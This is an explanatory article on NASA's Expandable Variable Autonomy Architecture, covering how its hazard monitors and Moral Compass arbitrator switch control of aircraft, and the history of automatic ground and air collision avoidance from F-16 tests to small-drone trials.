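# NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture and how it chooses between conflicting safety monitors

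## What EVAA is and why safety monitors can conflict

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) is flight-safety software that NASA developed at its Armstrong Flight Research Center in Edwards, California. It runs on board alongside a human pilot, an ordinary autopilot or a machine-learning program that flies the aircraft. Several small programs, called monitors, each watch for one kind of danger: the ground, other aircraft, the edge of permitted airspace, or a failure that forces a landing. When a monitor predicts an accident, EVAA takes control, flies an escape maneuver and then returns control. Sometimes two monitors predict different accidents at once and call for opposite maneuvers, so another component chooses which monitor controls the aircraft.

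Mark Skoog, then Armstrong's principal investigator for autonomy, led the work, which began with a certification problem. Before a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves flight software, the developer has to show by analysis and testing that the software will behave safely. Developers had no accepted way to show this for software that includes machine learning. In *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), an Aviation Week podcast with Skoog, the editor Graham Warwick attributed the problem partly to learned software responding differently to the same input. Warwick admitted he was oversimplifying, and many trained networks always give the same output for the same input. A more serious problem, which Warwick also mentioned, is that people cannot fully understand what happens inside such software, so testing cannot rule out a bad response to a situation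 the tests missed.

Runtime assurance (RTA) avoids this problem by letting the unproven software fly, monitoring it as it runs, and switching to a trusted fallback before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. Skoog, in *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, called the fallback a "deterministic safety net". Engineers then apply the strictest proof to the fallback, which is much smaller than the main software. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that checking the fallback gets no harder as the main software grows more complicated, and that engineers need not repeat the check each time that software is updated. They also warn that having a fallback does not justify flying a controller that nobody has any confidence in.

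### One intervention from start to finish

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Neither cockpit voice warnings nor the instructor's radio calls roused the student. Then the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), EVAA's predecessor, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

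In runtime assurance terms, the student was the untrusted controller, meaning any pilot, autopilot or learned software whose safety nobody has proved in advance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the industry standard for such designs, uses the term "complex function" for unproven software and hardware, including off-the-shelf parts that come without the usual aviation paperwork. It also allows a human to fill the role. As long as the flight is safe, the untrusted controller's commands pass to the flight controls unaltered.

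Meanwhile, a safety monitor, which is a small, separately tested program, watches for one kind of hazard and requests control when that hazard is imminent. Hook and Skoog describe the calculation for ground collision in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and motion, scans the relevant terrain and reduces it to a simplified profile, and predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape. Then it compares the path with the profile, allowing for the uncertainty in both. The escape path matters much more than the direction of the nose. A fighter pilot may dive at a hillside on purpose, and the monitor does not need to act while a pull-up would still clear the hill.

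The safety boundary is the limit that the aircraft must not cross, in this case the ground with some margin above it. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached the boundary would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has hit nothing yet but can no longer brake in time. A vehicle approaching a wall at speed *v*, with distance *d* left and maximum deceleration *a*, can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance needed. The ASTM standard therefore has designers set a trigger threshold inside the boundary, and the system takes over at that threshold. The system can still recover an aircraft that has passed the threshold, but crossing the boundary counts as a system failure. A threshold set too cautiously causes nuisance activations, in which a correctly working system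 intervenes unnecessarily.

At the threshold, the monitor sends its selection to the RTA switch, which controls whose commands reach the flight controls. ASTM requires the switch to pass on exactly one source at any time. On the F-16, the source changed from the student to the recovery manoeuvre, the trusted escape action. For Auto GCAS, this meant rolling to wings level and pulling up. According to NASA, the system returns full control to the pilot once the aircraft has cleared the nearby terrain.

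If the controller gets control back and immediately resumes the dive that caused the takeover, the monitor will trigger again, and the aircraft may switch back and forth between two sets of commands. Engineers call this chattering, and ASTM tells designers to prevent it. One way to reduce it is to keep the fallback in control until the aircraft meets a definite release condition, rather than releasing it as soon as the state looks safe.

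An EVAA monitor temporarily takes control of the aircraft, rather than just vetoing a command and leaving the original controller in charge. Skoog told Aviation Week that Auto GCAS briefly locks the pilot out, performs the avoidance manoeuvre and then immediately returns control. Hobbs and colleagues describe another family of designs, which correct the controller's command only as much as safety requires, whereas EVAA switches control to the monitor. The ASTM standard allows for an exception to the return of control. If the aircraft stays safe but never gets back inside the threshold, the recovery action keeps control. A forced landing after an engine failure would be an example.

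### Why NASA gave each hazard its own monitor

Auto GCAS protects only against hitting the ground. An aircraft flying without a pilot, or without a radio link to one, must also avoid other aircraft, masts and forbidden airspace, and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. The obvious way to extend Auto GCAS is to write one large monitor that handles all of these hazards.

In the Aviation Week interview, Skoog objected that a single monitor containing the logic for every hazard would defeat its own purpose. It would become as difficult to certify as an artificial intelligence because of its complexity, and would then need a safety monitor of its own. NASA's answer was functional partitioning, which Skoog set down as a design principle of EVAA and which gives each module a single safety function. Hook and Skoog contrast this design with a single "mother of all" monitor and argue that several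 simple programs are more robust and easier to verify than one complex program. Their argument is plausible, though it rests on engineering experience and not a measured comparison. An engineer can specify what a terrain monitor should do on every approach to a ridge far more easily if the monitor doesn't also have to account for traffic, a boundary to the north and a failing engine.

Partitioning also makes the system easier to extend. When somebody showed Skoog a source of weather data in 2021, he estimated that his team could have a weather monitor running in the simulator in less than four weeks, which he called a bold statement for the software world. EVAA had no weather monitor at the time, so the estimate was untested.

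Skoog compared the arrangement to the way pilots learn to scan, looking at the ground and then at the traffic and judging each by itself. The comparison fits the scanning but not the decision that follows, because separate monitors may produce several decisions where a pilot makes one.

### Rocks on one side, traffic on the other

Skoog's example shows how partitioning can make monitors conflict. An aircraft is about to hit another aircraft, so the traffic monitor calls for a turn away from it. There are rocks in that direction, so the terrain monitor calls for a turn the opposite way, towards the other aircraft.

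Neither monitor has malfunctioned. The traffic and terrain monitors each handle one hazard and have no data about the other's, so each could pass every test an engineer set for it alone. The fault appears only when they run together. Someone therefore still has to examine the combinations, which reduces the benefit of partitioning. Skoog's diagram of EVAA in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows eight hazard monitors for the later version, including terrain, traffic, obstacles, weather and people. Eight monitors make 28 possible pairs, and three can also trigger at once.

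The aircraft cannot obey both monitors, because their commands would pull against each other in what Skoog called a "force fight". Averaging a left turn and a right turn would send it straight ahead, on the course that set off both monitors. A fixed ranking that always put terrain first would be simple and predictable, but it would steer a small unpiloted drone away from the rocks and into an aircraft with people on board. The ASTM standard requires an arbitrator wherever monitors can conflict and leaves the rule to the designer. *ASTM F3269*, an account of the standard's revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on it, lists arbitration between monitors among the problems that researchers should study in greater detail.

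Some conflicts disappear when the aircraft has more escape maneuvers to choose from. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes a November 2025 flight in which the company Shield AI put a light aircraft between terrain and traffic on its right. A climbing left turn avoided both. Skoog's example is harder because no such maneuver is available, so one of the two monitors has to be overruled.

In EVAA, each monitor estimates how bad the outcome will be if it does not get control, which NASA calls the consequence. A component named the Moral Compass then gives control of the aircraft to the monitor that reports the highest consequence.

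### From the 1980s to 2026

Armstrong's work on automatic safety systems began with fighters in the mid-1980s. According to Hook and Skoog's timeline, the research on Auto GCAS ended in 2011, the US Air Force put the system into its F-16 fleet in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 fleet received it in late 2019. Between 2012 and 2017, the team restructured the software to fit any type of aircraft, including small drones and light aeroplanes.

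The name EVAA predates the multi-monitor system it is best known for. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* describes a one-year effort, starting in October 2011, to give predictable safety functions authority over learning software. The project's flight tests, on a four-rotor model helicopter, covered only ground collision, so no conflict between hazards could arise.

By NASA's count, the first phase of EVAA ran from 2015 to 2017 on a small drone, under a project called Traveler. It combined ordinary waypoint following with ground collision avoidance, a geofence (a software boundary around airspace) and a forced landing system. Flight tests began in May 2017. Skoog says the aim was to find out how the monitors interacted when they were not integrated with each other, which left the Moral Compass to reconcile them. The same research contributed to the first edition of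 ASTM's standard, published in October 2017.

The second phase, from 2018 to 2021, was a joint project with the US Department of Defense and the FAA called Resilient Autonomy. The team redesigned EVAA to carry many more monitors and added a coupler, a layer that translates EVAA's manoeuvre requests into commands for a particular aircraft's autopilot, so the same software could fly very different aircraft. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* describes plans to fly it on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone weighing about 120 pounds. The COVID-19 pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, so the work moved to simulators, some of them in the engineers' homes. The abstract of *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that, in these simulators, EVAA settled priority conflicts between simultaneous hazards and handled highly complex situations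 in a way that could exceed human abilities. The first-phase drone did fly with several monitors, but far fewer than the redesigned EVAA had.

Skoog had retired from NASA by March 2022, according to ICEAA's talk announcement, *Leveraging Multi-Monitor Run-Time Assurance* (2022). That year, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked with Armstrong on the interface that shows EVAA's intended actions to a human operator, and presented the project in *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture’s (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022). In autumn 2024, Skoog's company, Level 5 Autonomy Labs, joined Shield AI in building a new multi-monitor system to sit between Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, and an aircraft's flight controls. The two companies flew parts of it on three aircraft between June and November 2025. Logan wrote that December that the system was planned for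 release to customers in mid-2026.

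## Automatic ground collision avoidance on fighters, from the 1980s

The terrain monitor is the oldest part of EVAA. It dates from the mid-1980s, when the US Air Force was working on an experimental F-16 under its Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI) programme. Engineers wanted to prevent what the military calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Disorientation, distraction and blackouts in tight turns all cause it, and cockpit warnings help only if the pilot can still notice them and respond. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

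The AFTI system worked, but according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, data storage was not yet advanced enough to put it on operational aircraft. The method depends on storing a map of ground elevations on board.

In autumn 1998 the Air Force, Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Swedish air force finished testing a more capable version on a modified two-seat F-16. Sweden had a strong interest because its pilots routinely flew 100 feet above mountainous ground and hit it about twice as often as American pilots did. Mark Skoog, who later led EVAA, was the Air Force's test director. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account by a former flight test engineer who rode in the back seat, reports 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres, many of them dives at the desert floor or mountainsides. The team wanted to know whether the system would prevent crashes and whether it would get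 in the pilot's way. On one low-level run the test pilot flew about 200 feet up at more than 520 knots, hopping over power lines and rolling upside down to follow the far side of ridges, and the system never intervened. The engineer judged it about 95 percent ready for production, but nobody had funded a production programme.

### From sensing to hand-back

The 1998 system first determined the aircraft's position and motion from satellite and inertial navigation. To check the position, the computer used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, and compared the contours passing below with those in its stored map. The altimeter could not detect the ground whenever the jet was upside down, so the software then relied on inertial height.

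An onboard simulation of the F-16 ran continuously to predict the escape path the jet would follow if the recovery started at that moment. It allowed for fuel burned, the weight and drag of the weapons, and the computer's processing delay. Skoog explained that it simulated the roll to wings level in full detail, then switched to a simpler model of the pull-up that included how much speed the jet could trade for height.

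The software also selected an area of the map based on how the aircraft was manoeuvring and compressed the elevations there into a two-dimensional profile, so the computer only had to compare two curves. Greater uncertainty in either curve triggers the system earlier, so poor data makes it more intrusive. A later NASA diagram by Skoog shows an integrity check before the system sends any command.

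The computer used the two curves to work out how much time remained before the escape path would drop below a minimum height chosen by the pilot. Five seconds before that limit, two chevrons normally appeared on the pilot's head-up display and began to move toward each other. When their points touched, the autopilot took over.

The recovery was violent. If the jet was inverted with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed the nose towards the sky, throwing the crew against their straps, then rolled at 180 degrees a second. Once the bank angle fell below 90 degrees, it began pulling to 5 g, five times the force of gravity, increasing the load by about 4 g per second. "There's no reason to be delicate about the roll", Skoog told his passenger. If the jet was too slow to climb well, a voice called for more power, but an unconscious pilot could not respond. When the flight path pointed above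 the terrain ahead, the autopilot released the controls and the voice announced "You got it!"

The team had first let pilots override the recovery at any moment, because pilots insisted on final authority. Testing showed that a wrong stick movement lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude, so the team revised the design. The new version locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands but still let the pilot pull harder, or switch the system off with a paddle on the stick or a firm forward push. Being able to pull harder is useful to a pilot who regains consciousness during the recovery. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the F-16 student who blacked out over Arizona in 2016 came round during the recovery and added to the pull.

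### How much height a pull-up needs

A simplified calculation shows how late the system can afford to act. Suppose the wings are already level and the aircraft pulls out of a dive at constant speed *v*, with its wings producing *n* times its weight in lift. Gravity cancels one of those *n* units, and the rest bends the path into an arc of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g*(*n* − 1)),

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². An aircraft that starts at a dive angle γ and follows this arc until it is level loses a height of

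*h* = *r*(1 − cos γ).

At 257 metres a second (about 500 knots), a 5 g pull gives a radius of about 1,683 metres. In a 30-degree dive, 1 − cos γ is 0.134, so the aircraft loses about 226 metres (740 feet). The formula slightly overstates the loss because gravity does not act directly against the turn while the nose is down. Correcting for that gives about 222 metres.

Speed matters most, since doubling it quadruples the height needed. The strength of the pull also matters, and at 3 g the same aircraft would need about 451 metres. Any delay adds to the height needed, because the jet in this example is descending at 128 metres a second. A half-second roll from a 90-degree bank adds 64 metres, and a pilot who takes one second to react adds 128.

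One of the 1998 runs allows a rough check of the formula. The test pilot imitated a blackout, and the system triggered at about 12,200 feet above sea level, with the jet banked 110 degrees, 55 degrees nose-down and moving at 530 knots. The jet bottomed out 280 feet above a test floor of 6,000 feet. If the team measured that floor from the desert surface, which lies at about 2,300 feet, the jet lost some 3,600 feet. The formula gives 2,650 feet for the pull-up alone. The jet would descend the remaining 950 feet in about 1.3 seconds, which is close to the time it would need to roll and build up to 5 g.

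### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source effort to build similar software for civil aircraft, explains that doing no harm comes first because a recovery based on bad data could fly the aircraft into the ground. If the software cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, even though it may then miss a real emergency.

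The second requirement outranks the third because pilots will turn off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it can't protect them while it is off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) likewise puts preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system could prevent 98 percent of F-16 terrain accidents that kill pilots. If pilots left it off for half of their dangerous flying, it would prevent only 49 percent, and a less protective system that they kept on could easily prevent more.

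Nuisance activations are rare because the system waits until the last moment to act. A pilot who is awake and looking at the ground pulls up earlier to leave a margin. In the 1998 tests, according to the account, pilots typically began their own pull-up about 1.5 seconds before "they would hit the ground". This probably means 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible, because a jet in the 30-degree example needs 226 metres to recover and is only 193 metres up when it is 1.5 seconds from impact. A system that waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain for recovery will therefore rarely interrupt an alert pilot.

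Auto GCAS leaves only a thin margin, which suits fighters better than most aircraft. A fighter has enough thrust to climb away from nearly any terrain, so rolling wings-level and pulling up can be its only escape maneuver. Slower aircraft that climb poorly also need turning escapes, which NASA added in iGCAS, the adaptable successor to Auto GCAS.

### Into service, and the count of saves

In 2005 a Pentagon safety council set out to cut terrain accidents by 75 percent, and one of its working groups recommended Auto GCAS to do this. Whitcomb and colleagues describe the programme that followed, the Fighter Risk Reduction Program, as a joint effort of the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, Lockheed Martin and the Air Force's test centre. Flights began at Edwards in 2009. By the time they ended in autumn 2010, the team had made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure,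 according to Air Combat Command.

That is a strong result for a flight test, but if the recoveries were independent trials, zero failures in 1,670 would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about one in 560. The runs were also planned, so they could not include situations that nobody had anticipated.

NLR says that savings ultimately convinced the Pentagon to adopt the system. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that each dollar spent on it would preserve $65 in aircraft purchases. The Air Force began retrofitting F-16s in September 2014. Within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, the system had saved two pilots, the first during a steep strafing attack. More than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016. Lockheed Martin finished flight tests on the F-35 in 2018, and that fleet began receiving the system in 2019.

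By late 2017 the system had saved seven pilots and six aircraft; the numbers differ because one of the F-16s was a two-seater. Lockheed Martin (2019) counted eight pilots that July. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page now lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, all F-16s. The higher figure was still current on 2 December 2026, when Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business, repeated it as a minimum while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

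The accident record is better evidence than a list of saves, because each save depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, and the list leaves out any failures. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents in more than eight years of service. That is hard to attribute to luck, because such accidents had caused most of the fleet's pilot deaths.

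In September 2026 Aviation Week reported that the US Navy would begin fitting the system to its Super Hornet fighters and their electronic-warfare version, the Growler. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the F-16 version as still being expanded and upgraded.

### Avoiding other aircraft

Unlike terrain, another aircraft moves, has its own pilot, and may dodge in the same direction. The US and Sweden began working on this problem in 2001 with the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS). In June 2003, five pilots made 287 test runs in six F-16 flights against simulated aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin (2003). A ground station radioed the simulated aircraft's positions to the jet. That August, the team repeatedly flew two real F-16s at each other, and the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots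 test collision-avoidance system* reports that the system separated them every time.

FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* gives the system's usual clearance as about 100 feet. Sometimes the system returned control with the jet upside down and its nose 30 to 40 degrees below the horizon. At altitude this is only unpleasant, but near the ground an escape from another aircraft could have ended in a dive that required a second rescue.

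*Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) describes the redesign that followed. The redesign kept the same three requirements in the same order and limited the system to combat training, where most military mid-air collisions happen. Training rules usually keep aircraft 500 feet apart. To avoid interfering with legitimate flying, the system therefore had to act so late that two jets might pass closer than that.

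Each aircraft tracks the others by data link or radar and concentrates on the three that pose the greatest risk. It chooses among nine manoeuvres. Seven are 5 g pulls after rolling by a set amount, from 90 degrees left of the current bank to 90 degrees right. The eighth pushes the nose down, and the ninth continues whatever the pilot was doing. To save computing time, the software considers only three manoeuvres at once and discards some beforehand. In a nearly head-on encounter, it drops every left turn so that both aircraft turn right.

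Each cooperating aircraft broadcasts three candidate paths covering the next 4.5 seconds, and every aircraft scores the possible combinations by how far apart they would keep the group. Four aircraft produce 81 combinations. No aircraft is in charge, so all of them run the same calculation, which works only if they have the same data. Radio delays make that difficult, and if each computer reconsidered its choice in every processing cycle, the aircraft could get out of sync and choose conflicting manoeuvres. Turner and colleagues therefore let the software change its choice only at intervals.

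The software draws a cone around each aircraft's best escape path, which widens with uncertainty. When two cones touch, both aircraft manoeuvre. If the cones already overlap, the software does nothing, because the chosen combination of escape paths may be a bad one. Most manoeuvres last two or three seconds. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft are separating, or after 4.5 seconds at most.

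### Terrain and traffic on the same aircraft

In 2012, the two systems still had to be combined. The combined system, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), was first evaluated at the Air Force's test pilot school in 2015 and began flight testing at Edwards in 2016. It was the first fighter system in which a terrain monitor and a traffic monitor had to share one set of controls.

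Guy Norris of Aviation Week flew on one of the tests and described it in *Inside View*, republished by the blog Grams Luftfartsblogg in November 2017 as *acas for jagerfly veldig informativt*. In the hardest run, two F-16s flew head-on towards each other below 5,000 feet, through a gap between two peaks. For safety, the jets flew at altitudes 1,200 feet apart, while the software received data placing them at the same altitude. Both jets rolled right and pulled 5 g in a climbing turn. This took Norris's aircraft towards the nearer danger, a mountain called Skulls Peak. The jet skirted the peak and passed between it and the other aircraft. The pilot, Major Jameel Janjua, said the team was trying to force a choice between avoiding the airplane and avoiding the ground, and that "the smart decision is that it will avoid both".

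In a second run through the gap, Norris's jet overtook the other from behind, and the system flew it upwards. These runs show that Auto ICAS could satisfy both monitors in a confined space. Norris does not explain how the software chose. Auto ACAS already compared several escape paths, so an obvious method would be to discard any path that hit the ground and pick the best of the rest. The flights are consistent with that method. In both runs, though, there was a path that avoided both dangers, unlike in Skoog's example of the rocks and the traffic. Norris reports no test in which the system had to accept one danger to avoid the other.

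The tests also checked for nuisance activations. Janjua chased the other F-16 through a hard evasive roll and came within 375 feet of it, much closer than the training limit allowed. The system was set to sound a tone if it would have intervened, and no tone sounded. In a supersonic head-on run, with the jets closing at about 24 miles a minute, the recovery would have left 352 feet between them if they had actually been at the same altitude.

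Other runs went less well. On the first attempt at a shallow crossing, the system activated but neither aircraft manoeuvred, because both had entered what Norris calls the exclusion zones. On two repeats, only one jet turned away. Turner and colleagues describe two rules that could have this effect. One blocks any manoeuvre when the predicted paths already overlap, and the other stops the system from acting when aircraft are close enough to be flying in formation. Both rules would follow from putting "do no harm" first, but they leave some real collisions unprevented.

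The developers forecast that fitting Auto ICAS to the F-16 and F-35 fleets would save 40 pilots and 57 aircraft by 2040. After the tests, Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Ed Griffin, said there was "no official requirement" for it, so the date of any operational use was uncertain (Aviation Week, *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*).

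## Terrain avoidance on small drones, 2010 to 2015

From about 2010, Skoog's team at NASA adapted Auto GCAS to aircraft without a fighter's thrust, starting with a small drone. The work produced iGCAS, which later became EVAA's terrain monitor.

*Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, an Air Force Institute of Technology thesis that started from NASA's drone software, reports that NASA assumed a typical small drone climbs at 1,000 feet a minute at 60 knots with its wings level. At that rate, the drone gains about one foot for every six it flies forward, so it cannot outclimb a slope steeper than about 9.5 degrees. If the system could escape only by climbing straight ahead, it would have to take over far from a ridge, while the operator was still flying safely.

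Wind also matters more to a slow aircraft. According to the thesis, NASA recommended including wind in the predicted path if the wind would exceed 15 to 30 percent of the aircraft's speed. That threshold is 9 to 18 knots for the drone, an ordinary breeze, but 75 to 150 knots for a fighter flying at 500 knots.

The F-16's computer also simulated only one type of aircraft. NASA wanted software that could run on a phone and protect aircraft ranging from drones to helicopters.

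### One program for many aircraft

*Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, the patent on the design (Skoog, Prosser and Hook, 2017), separates the description of the aircraft from the logic that avoids the ground. A configuration file holds the constants that describe how a particular aircraft rolls, climbs and changes speed. Engineers adapt the software to another aircraft by changing those constants, without changing the avoidance logic.

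The aircraft model is deliberately simple. It predicts roll, pitch and speed, each in three phases: a delay with no change, an onset, and a steady state. The delay covers computing time, any radio link and the aircraft's own lag, plus the pilot's reaction time if a person has to fly the escape. According to the thesis, NASA considers a full simulation of the aircraft's motion unnecessary because the software already allows for uncertainty around each path. A simpler model saves computing power but needs a wider allowance, so the system triggers earlier.

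Light aircraft may also lack instruments that a fighter carries. The software can instead calculate bank angle from the rate of turn, for example, or estimate a downdraught from the horizontal wind and the shape of the hills.

NASA replaced the single pull-up with three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. In the thesis, the turns use a bank angle of 40 degrees and climb at 800 feet a minute, at a speed of 60 knots. The software tests all three escapes continuously and does not override the controller as long as at least one would clear the terrain. When the last remaining escape also fails the test, the software commands that escape, a rule the thesis calls "last man standing".

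A path fails when it touches a clearance buffer above the terrain, so the last escape still has room when the software commands it. Once the software commands an escape, it keeps to the chosen direction so it doesn't alternate between left and right. The escape ends when a straight climb would clear the terrain again.

### A ridge the drone cannot climb over

Suppose a drone is flying level at 60 knots, or 101 feet a second, towards a ridge that runs squarely across its path. The crest is 300 feet above the drone. The ground to the left is open, and a steep spur blocks the right.

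With a 100-foot buffer, the straight escape has to climb 400 feet. At 1,000 feet a minute, this takes 24 seconds, during which the drone covers about 2,430 feet.

The left turn needs much less room. An aircraft turning steadily at speed *v* and bank angle φ follows a circle of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan φ).

At 60 knots (30.9 metres a second) and 40 degrees of bank, the drone's turn radius is about 116 metres, or 380 feet. A quarter-turn brings it 380 feet closer to the ridge and leaves it flying alongside. The turn takes about six seconds, and the drone climbs only 80 feet in that time, so it stays below the crest and avoids the ridge by turning alone.

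With a margin of one second for delays (101 feet) and another 100 feet for position error and wingspan, the straight escape fails about 2,630 feet from the ridge and the left turn fails at about 580. The right turn fails earlier because of the spur. At 580 feet the software commands the left turn, and it returns control once the drone is pointing towards ground that a straight climb would clear.

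A system limited to the straight climb would have taken over about 20 seconds earlier. If the operator had already been planning to turn along the ridge, that takeover would have been a nuisance activation. The turning escapes are therefore as important for preventing nuisance activations as for saving the aircraft.

The example also shows why NASA worried about wind. A 15-knot tailwind would push the drone about 150 feet further towards the ridge during the quarter-turn, more than the whole allowance for position error and wingspan.

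Three fixed escape paths are not enough for every valley. If spurs blocked both sides, the straight climb would be the last escape to fail, and the system would have to act 2,630 feet out. In some valleys, the only escape might be a left turn followed by a right turn, which is not one of the three paths. Skoog and colleagues describe how the software could use its climb predictions and the terrain map to plan such sequences of turns.

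### Fitting the world's terrain onto a phone

To test escape maneuvers that turn, the software needs accurate ground heights to either side as well as ahead. Doubling the resolution of an elevation map quadruples its size, according to Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*. If a computer can hold only a few detailed maps, somebody has to swap them for different routes, and Tech Briefs, NASA's technology magazine, warns that people make mistakes when swapping them.

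NASA used the US Geological Survey's National Elevation Database for the continental United States, and elsewhere used measurements from a radar flown on the space shuttle in 2000. It distrusted the older military maps, which combined decades of data from different sources. According to the Have ESCAPE thesis, NASA found vertical errors of hundreds of feet in those maps, and in some places more than a thousand, with sudden jumps at lines of latitude and longitude. A false cliff of that size would trigger an unnecessary escape, and a missing hill could let the drone crash.

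An ordinary elevation map stores a height for every point on a grid. NASA's compression replaces groups of points with flat tiles and uses linear regression to match each tile to the slope of the ground. One large tile can represent a stretch of the Great Plains, while a mountain range needs many small ones. Engineers choose how much error to allow and can keep more detail in important areas.

The thesis reports that this reduced the world's data from 400 gigabytes to 170 megabytes, a factor of about 2,350. In 2016, Tech Briefs gave the ratio as 5,000 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the usual method. Plane & Pilot gives a range of 2,000 to 8,000. The ratio depends on the terrain and the permitted error, so these figures could all be correct.

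The compression loses accuracy because a regression tile runs through the middle of the heights it replaces, so a sharp peak can rise above it. The permitted error limits this problem, and iGCAS can add a map's recorded inaccuracy to its other uncertainties. The thesis still suggests that raw elevation data might be better, because compressing and gridding the heights both introduce error.

### The DROID flights

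NASA's test aircraft was the Dryden Remotely Operated Integrated Drone, or DROID, named after the research centre that became Armstrong in 2014. It had a small Piccolo autopilot linked to an Android phone. NASA stored the map and ran the avoidance software, written in Java, on the phone to show that both could fit into a small, light device.

Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) describes the last two flights, made that May over a dry lake among desert hills north-east of Edwards. The software avoided mountainous terrain in all five runs the article lists. The drone also crossed ridges five times, sometimes with all three escape maneuvers available and sometimes with only one. Finally, it patrolled the valley in both directions using a single escape maneuver. A photograph in NASA's *DROID* (2012) shows the aircraft in a hard climbing right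 turn away from a rocky ridge, so the software chose turns as well as pull-ups in flight.

With the phone on board, the system no longer needed a constant link to the ground station. The drone repeatedly lost contact just when it had to avoid the mountain, but Skoog, the project manager, said that it still began its recoveries consistently and close to the last possible moment. A monitor on the ground could not have sent a command at those moments, and hills are a common cause of lost radio contact.

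Unmanned Systems Technology reports that having several escapes noticeably reduced nuisance activations, but gives no count. In the worked example, turns let the system wait longer, which may explain the reduction. These flights included only five ridge crossings, split between the two settings, which was too few to show how large the improvement was.

The evidence that the system prevents crashes is also limited. It succeeded in all five attempts, but at 95 percent confidence, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent. The earlier flights add to the evidence, but the team planned those runs too.

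The faults the article lists were in the equipment, not the avoidance software. An actuator on the drone's left side stopped responding, so the team took the wing apart, found separated wires and repaired them in the field. The computers in the ground control van also had cooling problems. The avoidance software could not have compensated for the failed actuator, because it relies on the aircraft responding to the autopilot as the model predicts.

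### Inside a run at 45 knots

Skoog's slides on EVAA's background include one small-drone run, the sixth event of flight 18, which the team flew at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer. The slide lists only those settings, but the patent describes the steps the software follows in such a run.

The software first gets the drone's position, speed, bank and climb rate from the autopilot, along with the wind. It keeps nearby terrain in working memory as a three-by-three grid of square cells, each half a degree on a side, with the drone in the middle cell. When the drone crosses into the next cell, the software drops the row behind it and loads a new one ahead. Half a degree of latitude is 30 nautical miles, so a drone flying north at 45 knots would take 40 minutes to cross a cell.

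Next, the software simulates the three escapes faster than real time. It uses short time steps while the drone would be responding and rolling, and longer ones once the climb is steady.

Along each simulated path, it lays a chain of overlapping circles on the map and records the highest ground that each one touches. The radius of a circle is

*R* = √(*e*ₙ² + *e*ₜ²) + *b*,

where *e*ₙ is the uncertainty in the drone's position, *e*ₜ is the possible sideways error in the predicted track, and *b* is the wingspan. The track error is an angle, so *e*ₜ grows with distance. With a position error of 30 feet, a track error of 5 degrees and a wingspan of 10 feet, the radius 1,000 feet ahead would be about 100 feet. Where the circles are wide, the software uses a coarser map to save computing time.

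This gives a terrain profile for each escape, which the software compares with the drone's predicted heights. In this run the drone had to clear the terrain by 100 feet, the height it was assumed to gain in six seconds of straight climb. The software repeats these calculations throughout the flight and sends the command to the autopilot when the last escape fails.

### The Cirrus trial and the patent

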